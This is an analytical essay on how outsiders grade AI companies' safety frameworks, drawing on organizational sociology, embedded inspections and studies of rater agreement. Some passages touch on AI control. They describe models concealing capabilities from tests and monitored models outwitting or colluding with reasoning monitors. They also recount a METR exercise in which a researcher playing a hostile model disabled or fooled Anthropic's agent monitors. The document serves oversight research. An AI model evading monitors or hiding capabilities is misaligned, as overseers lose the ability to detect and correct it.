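Testing has a similar gap. A test can show that a model has an ability, but it cannot show that the model lacks it, because the testers may fail to draw the ability out or the model may conceal it. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model has a dangerous capability, and its tests detect that capability 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance that the model is dangerous is

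(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) = 0.024,

or about 2.4%. If the tests detect the capability only half the time, the figure is about 11%. A company that simply reports its model to be below the threshold treats both figures as zero. Collman and colleagues make this point by inserting missing words such as "we believe" and "we assess to" into the companies' own sentences.

Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. For models that might be able to undermine human control, Google DeepMind proposed automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning. The critics said the monitor could be a less capable model, which the monitored model might outwit, or a copy of the same model, which might collude with it. They wanted the company to estimate how likely it was to miss the point at which monitoring stopped being enough.

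They would accept rough numbers, since a 20% chance of disaster calls for different decisions from a 2% or 0.2% chance. They suspect that companies avoid publishing estimates because honest ones would frighten investors and legislators, but admit that they can only guess at the mix of motives and mistakes.

Four of the five companies have since replaced the documents under review, but most of the gaps remain, and one has grown. OpenAI's 2023 framework committed the company to searching continually for unknown kinds of catastrophic risk. Collman and colleagues welcomed this commitment but called it insufficient. Stelling and colleagues later found no such process in any of the twelve frameworks they scored.

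The two groups of researchers treat this omission very differently. In the SaferAI tool, the search for unknown risks counts for only 5% of the total, so a framework with no such search could still score 95%. The MIRI writers think this kind of averaging is a mistake. They compare the problem to cybersecurity, where a defender who covers 99% of the possible points of attack may still lose almost every time because the attacker looks for the remaining 1%.

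However, more is known about some safeguards than others. A company that copied the best answers of all twelve would score 74% for protecting its models against theft but only 40% for preventing misuse, and the median score for measures against loss of control is 6%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that security teams can borrow established methods from cybersecurity, while teams working on misuse have no equivalent. A knowledgeable reader therefore has a better basis for judging a plan against theft than a plan for controlling a model that resists oversight, the danger that most worries the MIRI writers.

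### Policy, practice and purpose

The remaining complaint comes from the sociology of organizations and is much older than the frameworks. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) asked why organizations adopt elaborate policies, programs and departments when researchers kept finding that daily work departed from them. They argued that society comes to see certain structures as the mark of a responsible organization. Organizations that adopt these structures gain legitimacy, resources and a better chance of survival, whether or not their work improves. Meyer and Rowan call these shared beliefs "myths" because people take them for granted without checking the results.

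General rules then conflict with particular cases. An organization could reject the rules, admit that it doesn't follow them or promise to reform, but each of these threatens its legitimacy or its support. Meyer and Rowan argue that it will usually keep the policy but let practice differ from it, which they call decoupling. Managers state goals vaguely, delegate the work to professionals and make inspection ceremonial. In one of their examples, hospitals undertake to treat patients rather than cure them, and try to ignore information on cure rates. Outside bodies such as accrediting agencies go along with this because accepting credentials at face value is easier than checking the work.

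They expect decoupling mainly where outsiders have trouble judging the product. A buyer can inspect a car, but it is harder to show that a high school graduate was poorly educated. The prevention of rare catastrophes is harder still to judge, because in most years a company would report no catastrophe whether its framework was excellent or useless.

The theory also predicts that organizations in the same industry will look alike on paper and differ in practice. If so, a grader who compares documents is comparing what differs least between companies. AI companies' scores in the SaferAI study vary widely, so their frameworks have not converged that far, but the laws that now require frameworks may make them more alike.

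None of this is an accusation of fraud. Meyer and Rowan write that people who publicly support a policy often also commit themselves to making things work behind the scenes, and they take no position on whether decoupled organizations are less effective overall. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) supports their caution about motives. It drew on 359 interviews at 17 multinational corporations and found that companies facing identical pressures separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination across the firm, the gap could be deliberate or arise without anyone planning it. Someone who has only read the policy can't tell which has happened.

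A company can also follow its policy faithfully without achieving the policy's purpose. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue that this gap between means and ends has become more common and more consequential than the gap between policy and practice. An AI company would have such a gap if it ran every promised test on schedule but the tests missed a dangerous capability. When organizations monitor activities without knowing whether those activities serve their goals, Bromley and Powell expect internal structures to grow more complex, reform to continue without end, and resources to drift away from the main purpose. Wijen (2014), in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, a theoretical paper on voluntary sustainability standards, argues that the problem arises especially in fields where people struggle to understand practices, causes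 and performance. Frontier AI safety fits that description well.

A compliance audit can reveal that a company skipped a test, but not that the test was the wrong one. Anthropic's planned third-party reviews have this limit because they cover procedure and not outcomes.

Clarke's *Mission Improbable* (1999), a sociological study of disaster planning, uses the term "fantasy documents" for plans that have no realistic chance of achieving their purpose. His examples include oil companies' promises to collect 10 million gallons spilled at sea and plans to evacuate Long Island after a nuclear accident. The US Postal Service had a plan for delivering mail after a nuclear war, which set out who would replace officials who died and what transport would be available. Guillén (2001), in a review of the book, recounts that members of Congress asked who would be left to write or read the letters. Clarke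 regards such plans as fundamentally rhetorical because they symbolize control over disasters that nobody can control.

Planners make these documents believable by likening an unfamiliar disaster to a familiar one. Guillén explains that electric utilities modeled their plans for nuclear accidents on plans that had worked for natural disasters. The comparison made deep uncertainty look like an acceptable risk, although a reactor accident raises problems that a storm doesn't, such as whether emergency workers will stay at their posts or go home to protect their families.

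SaferAI's grading criteria could reward the same kind of borrowing, because they give an AI company credit for adopting the committees and audits of older industries, whether or not these bring real control over AI.

Guillén reads Clarke as wavering between treating fantasy documents as having no effect and treating them as harmful because they make organizations less vigilant. Guillén suspects the latter. Clarke also describes disasters in which realistic planning reduced the damage, so not every plan for a rare event is a fantasy document.

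### Replies

Supporters of grading can answer the complaint about wording most directly, because a grader can see vague wording and mark it down, as Stelling and colleagues do. Coggins and colleagues likewise read the published text and found that the chief executive can overrule advisers. A low mark is then accurate, because the company has promised little. This doesn't answer the other complaints, since a company can firmly promise a safeguard that doesn't work, or ignore the promise later.

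Companies' own defense is that flexibility may be right when nobody knows what will work. If Google DeepMind fixed its safeguards today for a model that arrives in two years, it might bind itself to the wrong ones. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may suit a framework meant to help a company learn, but say it causes trouble when regulators and the public need something to enforce. The companies' defense excuses some of the open wording, but it assumes, as the MIRI writers do, that nobody knows which measures would suffice. It also doesn't make the grade more informative, because people can predict less from the text when a company leaves more open.

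A company could state the highest chance of catastrophe it will accept and estimate how often its tests miss a dangerous capability, while still choosing its safeguards later. That would meet much of what Collman and colleagues ask for. Until companies do this, a grader reading the text can at best identify safeguards that would clearly fail, as Titus did with OpenAI's plan for a model able to copy itself, but cannot establish that the others are strong enough.

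Even if a company writes its framework for show, critics can hold it to the published text. Rival researchers, journalists and, increasingly, regulators compare AI companies' promises with their conduct, whereas the outsiders Meyer and Rowan describe take policies at face value. xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results, so Stelling and colleagues could point out that it released its Grok 4 model without a report on its evaluations. A policy adopted mainly for appearances can therefore come to constrain the company, especially once a state can fine it for violations.

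This works only for promises firm enough that a breach would be clear. It brings a company's practice closer to its policy, but it doesn't make the policy's measures more likely to achieve their aims. It also depends on what outsiders can observe. Anyone can notice that a promised report is missing, but critics need information from inside the company to know whether it tested its model properly or whether its chief executive overruled the safety advisers.

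## The case for inspecting the company as well as its document

A third group, between the supporters of text-only grading and the skeptics, thinks outsiders can judge a framework before a crisis if they see more than the published text. This group wants them to interview the company's staff, read its records and test its safeguards. The audit option in the GovAI rubric is based on the same idea.

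In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked every frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access", in an essay quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). The team would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this without waiting for its competitors.

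### What access adds

Anthropic's framework promises classifiers that block dangerous uses of its models. In August 2026 the company disclosed that one of these protections had had a gap for eleven months. Anthropic had not noticed it earlier, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's account of its risks. Anyone grading the framework during those months would have correctly given credit for the classifiers, because the text promised them. An inspector with access to the system could have found the gap, but Anthropic's own staff had that access and missed it for most of a year, so access does not make such a discovery likely.

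Some invented figures show how much a clean inspection is worth. Take the earlier example, with 0.7 for the commitment staying in force, 0.8 for adherence and 0.6 for the measures working, or 0.34 overall. Suppose inspectors catch a company that isn't following the commitment 70% of the time and never wrongly accuse one that is. After a clean inspection, the chance that the company follows the commitment is

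0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.93,

and the overall chance rises only to 0.7 × 0.93 × 0.6 = 0.39. A bad result is more useful. It turns up 14% of the time, and it reveals that the protection is missing while the company can still restore it. Neither result changes the 0.7, since an inspector who confirms that a company follows its policy today can't stop it from rewriting the policy next year.

Inspection could also end the companies' control over news of their safety incidents. Nolan (2026) observed in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about them.

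### Forms of inspection

To audit adherence, an auditor lists the framework's commitments and works out what record each would leave if kept, such as a dated test log or the minutes of a release decision. The auditor then samples those records, interviews the people who did the work, and reports each departure with the company's explanation. Comparing dates, for example, would reveal a late round of evaluations like the one Anthropic itself disclosed. Anthropic has promised yearly outside reviews, but there are few public examples of independent audits against a whole framework.

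Outside review of a risk report has a longer public record. In such a review, outsiders check whether the evidence supports the company's conclusion about how much risk its models pose. In a pilot with Anthropic, METR (2025) received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the unredacted text of Anthropic's report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, and found that it generally presented the evidence clearly.

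A review that METR published in May was much more critical. Anthropic had argued in a risk report that Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models carried a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of its evidence was a survey of how people used the model. METR (2026) found that the survey had too few respondents and overly coarse questions, and that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". METR also faulted the argument for overlooking that AI might greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but would probably have rejected it on the report's evidence alone. A text-only grader could have recorded that Anthropic publishes risk reports, but would have had no reason to mark down the reasoning in this one.

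Drills can test a company's people and procedures. In one, organizers might tell staff that a model due for release the next morning has just crossed a threshold. They would record who learns of it, how long staff take to restrict access, and whether the safety advisers can reach the person who decides. The results would give some evidence of the safety team's autonomy. Public results from such drills at AI companies are hard to find.

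In a worst-case exercise, testers give an attacker generous advantages and see whether the safeguard still holds. METR ran one at Anthropic in early 2026, trying to defeat the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehavior. One of its researchers worked inside the company for weeks, with access to internal systems, and played a hostile model. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, according to METR's (2026) summary of the work. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models would find the monitors very hard to beat, because models plan in writing that the company can monitor.

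METR (2026) reported that Anthropic had since fixed some of the weaknesses the exercise found, and that none severely undermined the main claims of its sabotage report. The exercise produced direct evidence on whether a safeguard works, which no one could have obtained by reading a framework. That evidence is valid only for a limited time, because the reassuring part of the result depends on models continuing to plan where monitors can see them.

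### The arrangements of late 2026

Outside testing used to focus on the models. OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged outside tests of abilities such as deception and offensive hacking. Newer arrangements place outsiders inside the company, where they can also study how it trains and monitors its models.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. Anthropic said it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Sizov's Ukrainian article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic compared them to the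 examiners whom regulators station in the largest banks. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the team as they would with colleagues.

Anthropic is also working with a second evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Anthropic holds that evaluators should be independent and own no equity in the company they assess. Unlike METR, a nonprofit funded by donations, Accenture has a commercial interest in AI because its business includes helping clients adopt it.

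On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, the safety organizations Apollo Research and Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the terms of their pilots, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes further details about every assessor's pilot except Transluce's.

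| Assessor | Access | Scope | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with company laptops, office space, and tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Models, safety practices, incidents and risk management | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, and METR can say whether it thinks them justified |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports; OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable |
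| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; a handful of models, selected internal tests and past transcripts | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Editorial control, but no results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| METR at OpenAI | Model versions and monitoring records from one large training run | Misbehavior that OpenAI's tests may have missed; a further test of monitors is under discussion | OpenAI's general terms |
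| Goodfire at OpenAI | Internal workings of models | Monitoring and correcting training runs | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but researchers told NPR that the program falls far short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz agrees, though he welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to act voluntarily. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and it expects to begin a more complete assessment in early 2027.

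Two of OpenAI's restrictions affect the evidence that inspection is best placed to provide. Apollo Research can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an employee said that executives routinely ignored the safety advisers, OpenAI could keep this out of the report by declining to attest to it, although Apollo could disclose that OpenAI had declined. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, so readers of its report will learn nothing specific about the unreleased models it examines. This could matter because some of OpenAI's commitments apply before release. The board's Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's full findings.

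The four OpenAI assessments are also narrower than an audit of adherence. They cover model behavior and the quality of tests and monitoring, but none is meant to check each commitment in the Preparedness Framework. All four could go well and it would still be unclear whether OpenAI's leadership follows the document that outsiders grade.

### First findings

Transluce's access was due to begin only in early December, but METR has already published findings on Anthropic. METR's researchers analyzed internal data over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and interviewed employees. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the acceleration to AI itself.

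METR also checked Anthropic's August risk report against a private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This matters to anyone relying on a framework because a safeguard tied to a threshold takes effect only if the company recognizes that a model has reached it.

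The private version was also less certain than the public one. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording matched the company's best estimate but did not show how close that estimate was to two.

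Readers can't check most of this for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. For this assessment Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it described in October. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe the important redactions in general terms, so the public learned METR's judgment and roughly what kind of evidence it was based on.

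### Consent, timing and standards

Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic, because Anthropic can revoke METR's authority and METR has too few staff and too little independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks that under the independence rules for accountants, METR would probably have to recuse itself. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, according to Chan and Huamani, but the companies supply access and free use of their models. The comparison with banks also has a weakness, since a bank examiner works for a regulator with legal powers, while METR works at a company's invitation.

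METR has criticized Anthropic in public despite these ties, as the reviews of May and November show. In both cases, though, METR agreed that the risk was low, so its criticism did not threaten a release. Nobody yet knows what would happen if an invited inspector concluded that a company should withdraw its most profitable model.

Supporters of inspection reply that openness about the terms of an inspection discourages companies from interfering. Transluce will report what access it requested and what OpenAI declined, and it can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee. This helps with a company that cares about its reputation for safety, but it would do little about one that never invited inspectors. Only a legal duty would make such a company admit them.

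Timing is an easier problem to solve. Suppose an inspector makes one six-week visit to a company each year, and a lapse begins at a random point in the year and lasts one week. The chance that the visit and the lapse overlap is (6 + 1)/52, or about 13%. For a lapse of 20 weeks, it is 50%. Good records let the inspector look back beyond the visit, and a permanent team avoids the problem altogether. Repeating assessments also helps. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as companies, using non-public information and their most capable internal models. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically rather than tied to product launches. But even a permanent team sees mostly ordinary weeks, and a company that follows its rules in those weeks may behave differently when following them requires a large sacrifice.

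The lack of a standard is harder to fix. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove. There is no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control, and a company may have trained its models to do well on the available tests. Even an inspector with complete access would still face the skeptics' complaint that nobody knows which safeguards are enough. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

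Cotra, who works at METR, wants outside investigators to behave more like scientists by forming hypotheses about the risk, looking for evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Other researchers could then judge the evaluators, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. The redactions in METR's November assessment show that current practice is far from that ideal.

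An inspector can use the framework itself as the standard for judging adherence, provided its wording is firm enough. If a company commits to running tests every three months, an inspector can check whether it did. If the company commits only to test "as appropriate", the inspector can describe what it did but can't call it a breach. Supporters of inspection therefore also have a reason to want someone to grade the text.

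### Where the three views part

Text-only grading depends heavily on agreement between graders, since a grade that changes with the grader is a poor basis for ranking companies. Inspectors have more evidence but still have to interpret it. According to Brinsa, most but not all of the METR staff on the November assessment judged that the pace had probably doubled. Agreement between graders would only slightly weaken the skeptics' case, because it doesn't make a score valid.

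These groups disagree more sharply about results. If supporters of text-only grading are right, organizations with better documents should do better when something goes wrong. Skeptics expect little or no relationship between the quality of a document and later performance. Supporters of inspection expect on-site assessments to predict performance better than documents do. AI companies' frameworks have rarely been tested in practice, so much of the evidence comes from older fields, such as medicine and emergency planning, where researchers can compare ratings with later performance.

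The views also differ on what companies do when a commitment becomes hard to keep. If companies usually keep their word, a careful reader can learn much of what matters from the text. If they quietly break their commitments, inspectors can find breaches that a reader would miss. But if they rewrite the framework first, an inspector will find them in full compliance with a weaker policy, and any earlier grade or audit will apply to a version no longer in force.

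## Whether different graders give the same grade

For two decades, medical researchers have studied agreement between graders of clinical practice guidelines, which are published recommendations on how to diagnose or treat a condition. Like AI safety frameworks, these guidelines vary in quality, and outsiders score them with fixed lists of criteria. Separate teams have often graded the same guideline, so their scores can be compared.

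The most widely used grading tool is AGREE II (Appraisal of Guidelines for Research and Evaluation). The evidence on its reliability is mixed, though the AGREE Trust's *Practice Guidelines* describes it as "a valid and reliable tool" for any guideline in any disease area.

### How AGREE II works

AGREE II has 23 items in six groups, called domains. *Guideline appraisal with AGREE II* (Hoffmann-Eßer, Siering and colleagues, 2017) lists all 23; the examples below are paraphrases.

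| Domain | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and purpose | 3 | The guideline specifically describes the health questions it covers |
| Stakeholder involvement | 3 | The developers sought the views of patients or the public |
| Rigour of development | 8 | The developers searched for evidence systematically |
| Clarity of presentation | 3 | Readers can easily find the key recommendations |
| Applicability | 4 | The developers considered what the recommendations would cost to apply |
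| Editorial independence | 2 | The funder's views did not influence the content |

Graders rate each item from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). They then convert the ratings in each domain into a score from 0 to 100:

domain score = 100 × (points given − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible).

Suppose two graders rate the four applicability items. One gives 5, 4, 2 and 3, a total of 14, and the other gives 6, 4, 3 and 5, a total of 18. Together they have given 32 points. The lowest possible total is 8 and the highest is 56, so the domain score is

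100 × (32 − 8) / (56 − 8) = 50.

The first grader's ratings come to 42 and the second's to 58. A reader who sees only the average of 50 can't tell that the graders were 16 points apart.

Each grader also rates the guideline's overall quality from 1 to 7 and recommends using it, using it with modifications, or not using it. Graders are supposed to make these judgments with the items in mind rather than calculate them. Hoffmann-Eßer and colleagues found that 10 of 70 publications that rated overall quality had apparently averaged the domain scores.

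### Measuring agreement

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, compares two sources of variation in scores. Documents differ from one another, and graders differ about the same document. In its simplest form,

ICC = variance between documents / (variance between documents + variance between graders of the same document).

If the documents' true scores have a variance of 100 and grader error adds a variance of 300, the ICC for a single grader is 100/400, or 0.25, so only a quarter of the variation in scores comes from differences between the documents.

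Averaging helps because independent errors partly cancel. With six graders, the variance of the average error falls from 300 to 300/6 = 50, while the differences between documents stay the same. The ICC of the averaged score is therefore 100/150, or 0.67. The general rule, known as the Spearman-Brown formula, is

ICC of the average of *k* graders = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*),

where *r* is the ICC for one grader. Averaging can't remove an error that the graders share. If all six overlook the same footnote, the average overlooks it too.

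The ICC also depends on how varied the documents are. If the variance between documents in this example fell from 100 to 25, the ICC for one grader would drop to 0.08, even if the graders were just as careful. This could happen with AI frameworks if laws push companies to include the same contents.

### Physical therapists

MacDermid, Brooks and colleagues (2005), in *Reliability and validity of the AGREE instrument used by physical therapists*, tested the original AGREE, which had 23 items in the same six areas but a four-point scale. They recruited 69 physical therapists and classed each as a generalist, clinical specialist or researcher. Each therapist studied the tool, took a multiple-choice test on it, graded a practice guideline and discussed the result with colleagues in a one-hour conference call. The therapists then graded guidelines by mail, without conferring. Each of the 55 guidelines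 received six sets of scores, two from each class of therapist.

| Domain | ICC, one grader | ICC, average of six |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and purpose | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Stakeholder involvement | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Rigour of development | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| Clarity and presentation | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Applicability | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Editorial independence | 0.35 | 0.76 |

The second column follows from the first by the Spearman-Brown formula, give or take rounding. (The study's abstract attributes the 0.96 to a pair of graders, but the detailed results give it for all six.)

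Agreement was highest on rigour of development, where many items concern facts about method, such as how the developers looked for evidence. MacDermid and colleagues argue that such items have something close to a true answer, so disagreement is mostly error. Two competent therapists may reasonably differ on applicability, because a recommendation that is practical in one clinic may not be in another. More training would reduce the error but not these differences in perspective.

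The figure for editorial independence was low partly because some guidelines disclosed their funding in footnotes, which some graders missed. A score's correlation with any later outcome can be no higher than the square root of the score's reliability. For editorial independence, that limit is 0.59 for one therapist's score and 0.87 for the average of six therapists' scores.

The therapists agreed least on whether to recommend the guideline, which is the question that matters most to a user. MacDermid and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.20 for pairs of generalists, 0.25 for specialists and 0.39 for researchers. So two trained people could broadly agree on how carefully a guideline was made and still disagree on whether to recommend it.

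Published appraisals show more agreement. Of 797 guidelines with a recommendation for or against use, Hoffmann-Eßer and colleagues counted 708 with a consistent verdict and at least 19 for which some graders had answered "yes" and others "no". But appraisal teams often publish only a single final recommendation, so this count misses disagreements they settled in discussion.

MacDermid and colleagues advise using at least three graders and report that adding more did not consistently help. But in their data, averaged grades were somewhat more reliable with six graders than with three in every domain, although reliability for applicability rose only from 0.85 to 0.86. The extra graders agreed less well with the others on applicability, which offset most of the benefit of averaging more grades.

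*The structure of the quality of clinical practice guidelines* (Hatakeyama, Seto and colleagues, 2019) reports better agreement, but its graders may not have agreed on which guidelines were best. Three experienced librarians and guideline researchers graded 206 Japanese guidelines with AGREE II, and their ICC was 0.758 (95% confidence interval 0.746 to 0.770). A comparison of 206 guidelines would normally give an interval about four times as wide, so the researchers probably pooled several thousand ratings of individual items. Some items score high for nearly every guideline and others score low. For example, the average was 6.3 for describing objectives and 3.3 for seeking patients' views. Graders who agree on that pattern will have a fairly high ICC even if they rank the guidelines differently.

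### Seventeen teams on low back pain

The therapists in MacDermid's study had the same training and instructions. Teams that work separately, each with its own habits, are a harder test and more like the organizations that now grade AI companies. *More than one third of clinical practice guidelines on low back pain* (Gianola, Bargeri and colleagues, 2022) collected 17 published appraisals in which different teams had used AGREE II to grade guidelines for low back pain. Together, the teams graded 106 guidelines, of which 43 were graded by at least two teams and 23 by at least three.

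For the 23 guidelines, Gianola and colleagues calculated one ICC for a single team and another for the average of all the teams that had graded the guideline. Six teams had graded a 2017 guideline from the Belgian Health Care Knowledge Centre, for example. The single-team ICC was 0.25 and the averaged one was 0.66, almost exactly as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts:

6 × 0.25 / (1 + 5 × 0.25) = 0.67.

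The 0.66 applies to the average score across all six appraisals. The 0.25 applies to the score from a single appraisal, which is usually all that someone looking up a guideline's grade will find.

This affects the study's main result, that agreement was "substantial/perfect" for 78% of the guidelines, because that percentage uses the averaged ICCs. The single-team ICC met the same standard for substantial agreement, at least 0.61, for only 10 of the 23 guidelines (43%), and its median was 0.54. A 2016 guideline from Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence counts as having perfect agreement because its averaged ICC is 0.84, but its single-team ICC is 0.39. The averaged ICC is high mainly because so many teams graded the guideline.

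These ICCs have a more basic limitation, because they don't compare guidelines with one another. For each guideline, Gianola and colleagues took the six domain scores from each team and measured how well the teams agreed on which domains were strong and which were weak. Teams can agree on that and still rank the guidelines differently. In an invented example, two teams grade guidelines P and Q:

| | Scope | Stakeholders | Rigour | Clarity | Applicability | Independence | Mean |
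|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, team 1 | 90 | 60 | 50 | 80 | 30 | 50 | 60 |
| P, team 2 | 85 | 55 | 45 | 75 | 25 | 45 | 55 |
| Q, team 1 | 85 | 55 | 45 | 75 | 25 | 45 | 55 |
| Q, team 2 | 90 | 60 | 50 | 80 | 30 | 50 | 60 |

The ICC is 0.97 for each guideline, but team 1 prefers P and team 2 prefers Q.

The ICC can also be low when teams give similar scores. A 2018 guideline from the Canadian Chiropractic Guideline Initiative had a single-team ICC of only 0.28, although only two of the 23 guidelines had domain scores that were closer together across the three teams. Both teams that gave it a quality label called it high. The ICC was low because the guideline did about equally well in most domains, so there were few differences between domains for the teams to agree on.

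The overall quality scores that Gianola and colleagues list allow a rough check of whether teams ranked the guidelines similarly. One team scored 18 of the 23 guidelines, and four other teams each scored at least eight of the same ones. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two teams put the guidelines in the same order, −1 when the orders are reversed, and about 0 when they are unrelated. Between the first team and each of the other four, it was 0.79, 0.72, 0.60 and −0.02. Three teams thus agreed fairly well with the first on which guidelines were better, while the fourth team's ranking was essentially unrelated to the first's. These estimates are imprecise because each comparison covers only eight to ten guidelines, but they are more relevant than the ICCs to someone using the rankings.

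Some disagreements were extreme. One team scored a 2017 Canadian guideline at 89 out of 100 and called it excellent, another gave it 3.5 out of 7 and called it low quality, and a third advised against using it. All the teams that labelled a guideline's quality agreed for 10 of the 19 guidelines that could be compared. But AGREE II has no official quality labels, so each team chose its own cut-offs, and two teams could have given the same guideline identical scores but different labels.

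Editorial independence again produced the most disagreement, followed by applicability and stakeholder involvement. Gianola and colleagues suggest several reasons. One item may combine several questions, and graders differ in which they consider important. Evidence on applicability is often in supplementary documents that not every team finds. Guideline developers may also disclose a financial interest without explaining whether it created a conflict, so graders have to decide for themselves. In addition, 65% of the appraisals did not report whether the graders had training, and only 18% used the four graders that the AGREE II manual recommends.

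Graders of AI frameworks face similar difficulties. They have to judge whether a company's safety officers are independent and whether a commitment is practical, and medical graders agree least on questions of this kind. Some companies also spread the relevant information across several documents.

### Better instructions, and AI models as graders

Detailed instructions can greatly improve agreement, as Mao, Wang and colleagues reported in *Improvement of Clinical Practice Guideline Appraisal by Human Experts and AI Agents* (2026). Four people graded each of 227 rehabilitation guidelines. All four had trained with the AGREE II manual and tutorial, but their first-round ICCs ranged from −0.09 to 0.66, depending on the domain. A negative value means that the graders disagreed about the same guideline more than would be expected by chance.

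After the graders met to discuss their differences, the ICCs rose to between 0.43 and 0.81. The team then wrote a workbook that reduced the seven-point scale to three levels of performance and gave examples for each item. With the workbook, the ICCs rose to between 0.84 and 0.93. Some of this improvement may have come from discussing and regrading the same guidelines, but agreement stayed about as high when the team later updated its search and graded again. Mao and colleagues used a modified ICC that adjusts for lopsided ratings, so their figures aren't directly comparable with those from other studies.

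They also had two language models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1-mini, grade 221 of the guidelines. Each model gave a score and a written justification for every item. The table shows how well the models agreed with two human experts, whose ICC with each other was 0.752.

| Model | AGREE II alone | With the workbook |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.613 | 0.709 |
| o1-mini | 0.629 | 0.687 |

Mao and colleagues then tried six guidelines on knee ligament surgery, which is outside rehabilitation, and compared the results with another team's published scores. DeepSeek-R1 reached an ICC of 0.711 with the published scores, and the two human experts reached 0.734 and 0.651. DeepSeek-R1 took about five and a half minutes per guideline, while the experts averaged about eleven. Six guidelines are too few for a firm conclusion, but both models are old by the standards of late 2026, so current models would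 probably do better.

The models sometimes cited the wrong section or read ambiguous text too confidently, and models grading AI frameworks could make the same mistakes. Mao and colleagues also warn that without detailed guidance, a model may give credit for a phrase such as "systematic search" without checking what the developers did. A model that graded frameworks this way would reward companies for using the right vocabulary. A model might also have to grade the company that developed it, which could create a conflict of interest.

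Higher agreement between graders doesn't make their scores valid. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement in agreement they report reflects consistency within a shared set of rules, not independent validation.

### SaferAI's process

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI used checklists and a seven-step scale, which gave their graders much the same kind of help as the workbook. One researcher first scored risk identification, risk analysis and risk treatment, and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores to check that the reasons were sound and that the same standard applied to every company. The team repeated this until "disagreements were minimal".

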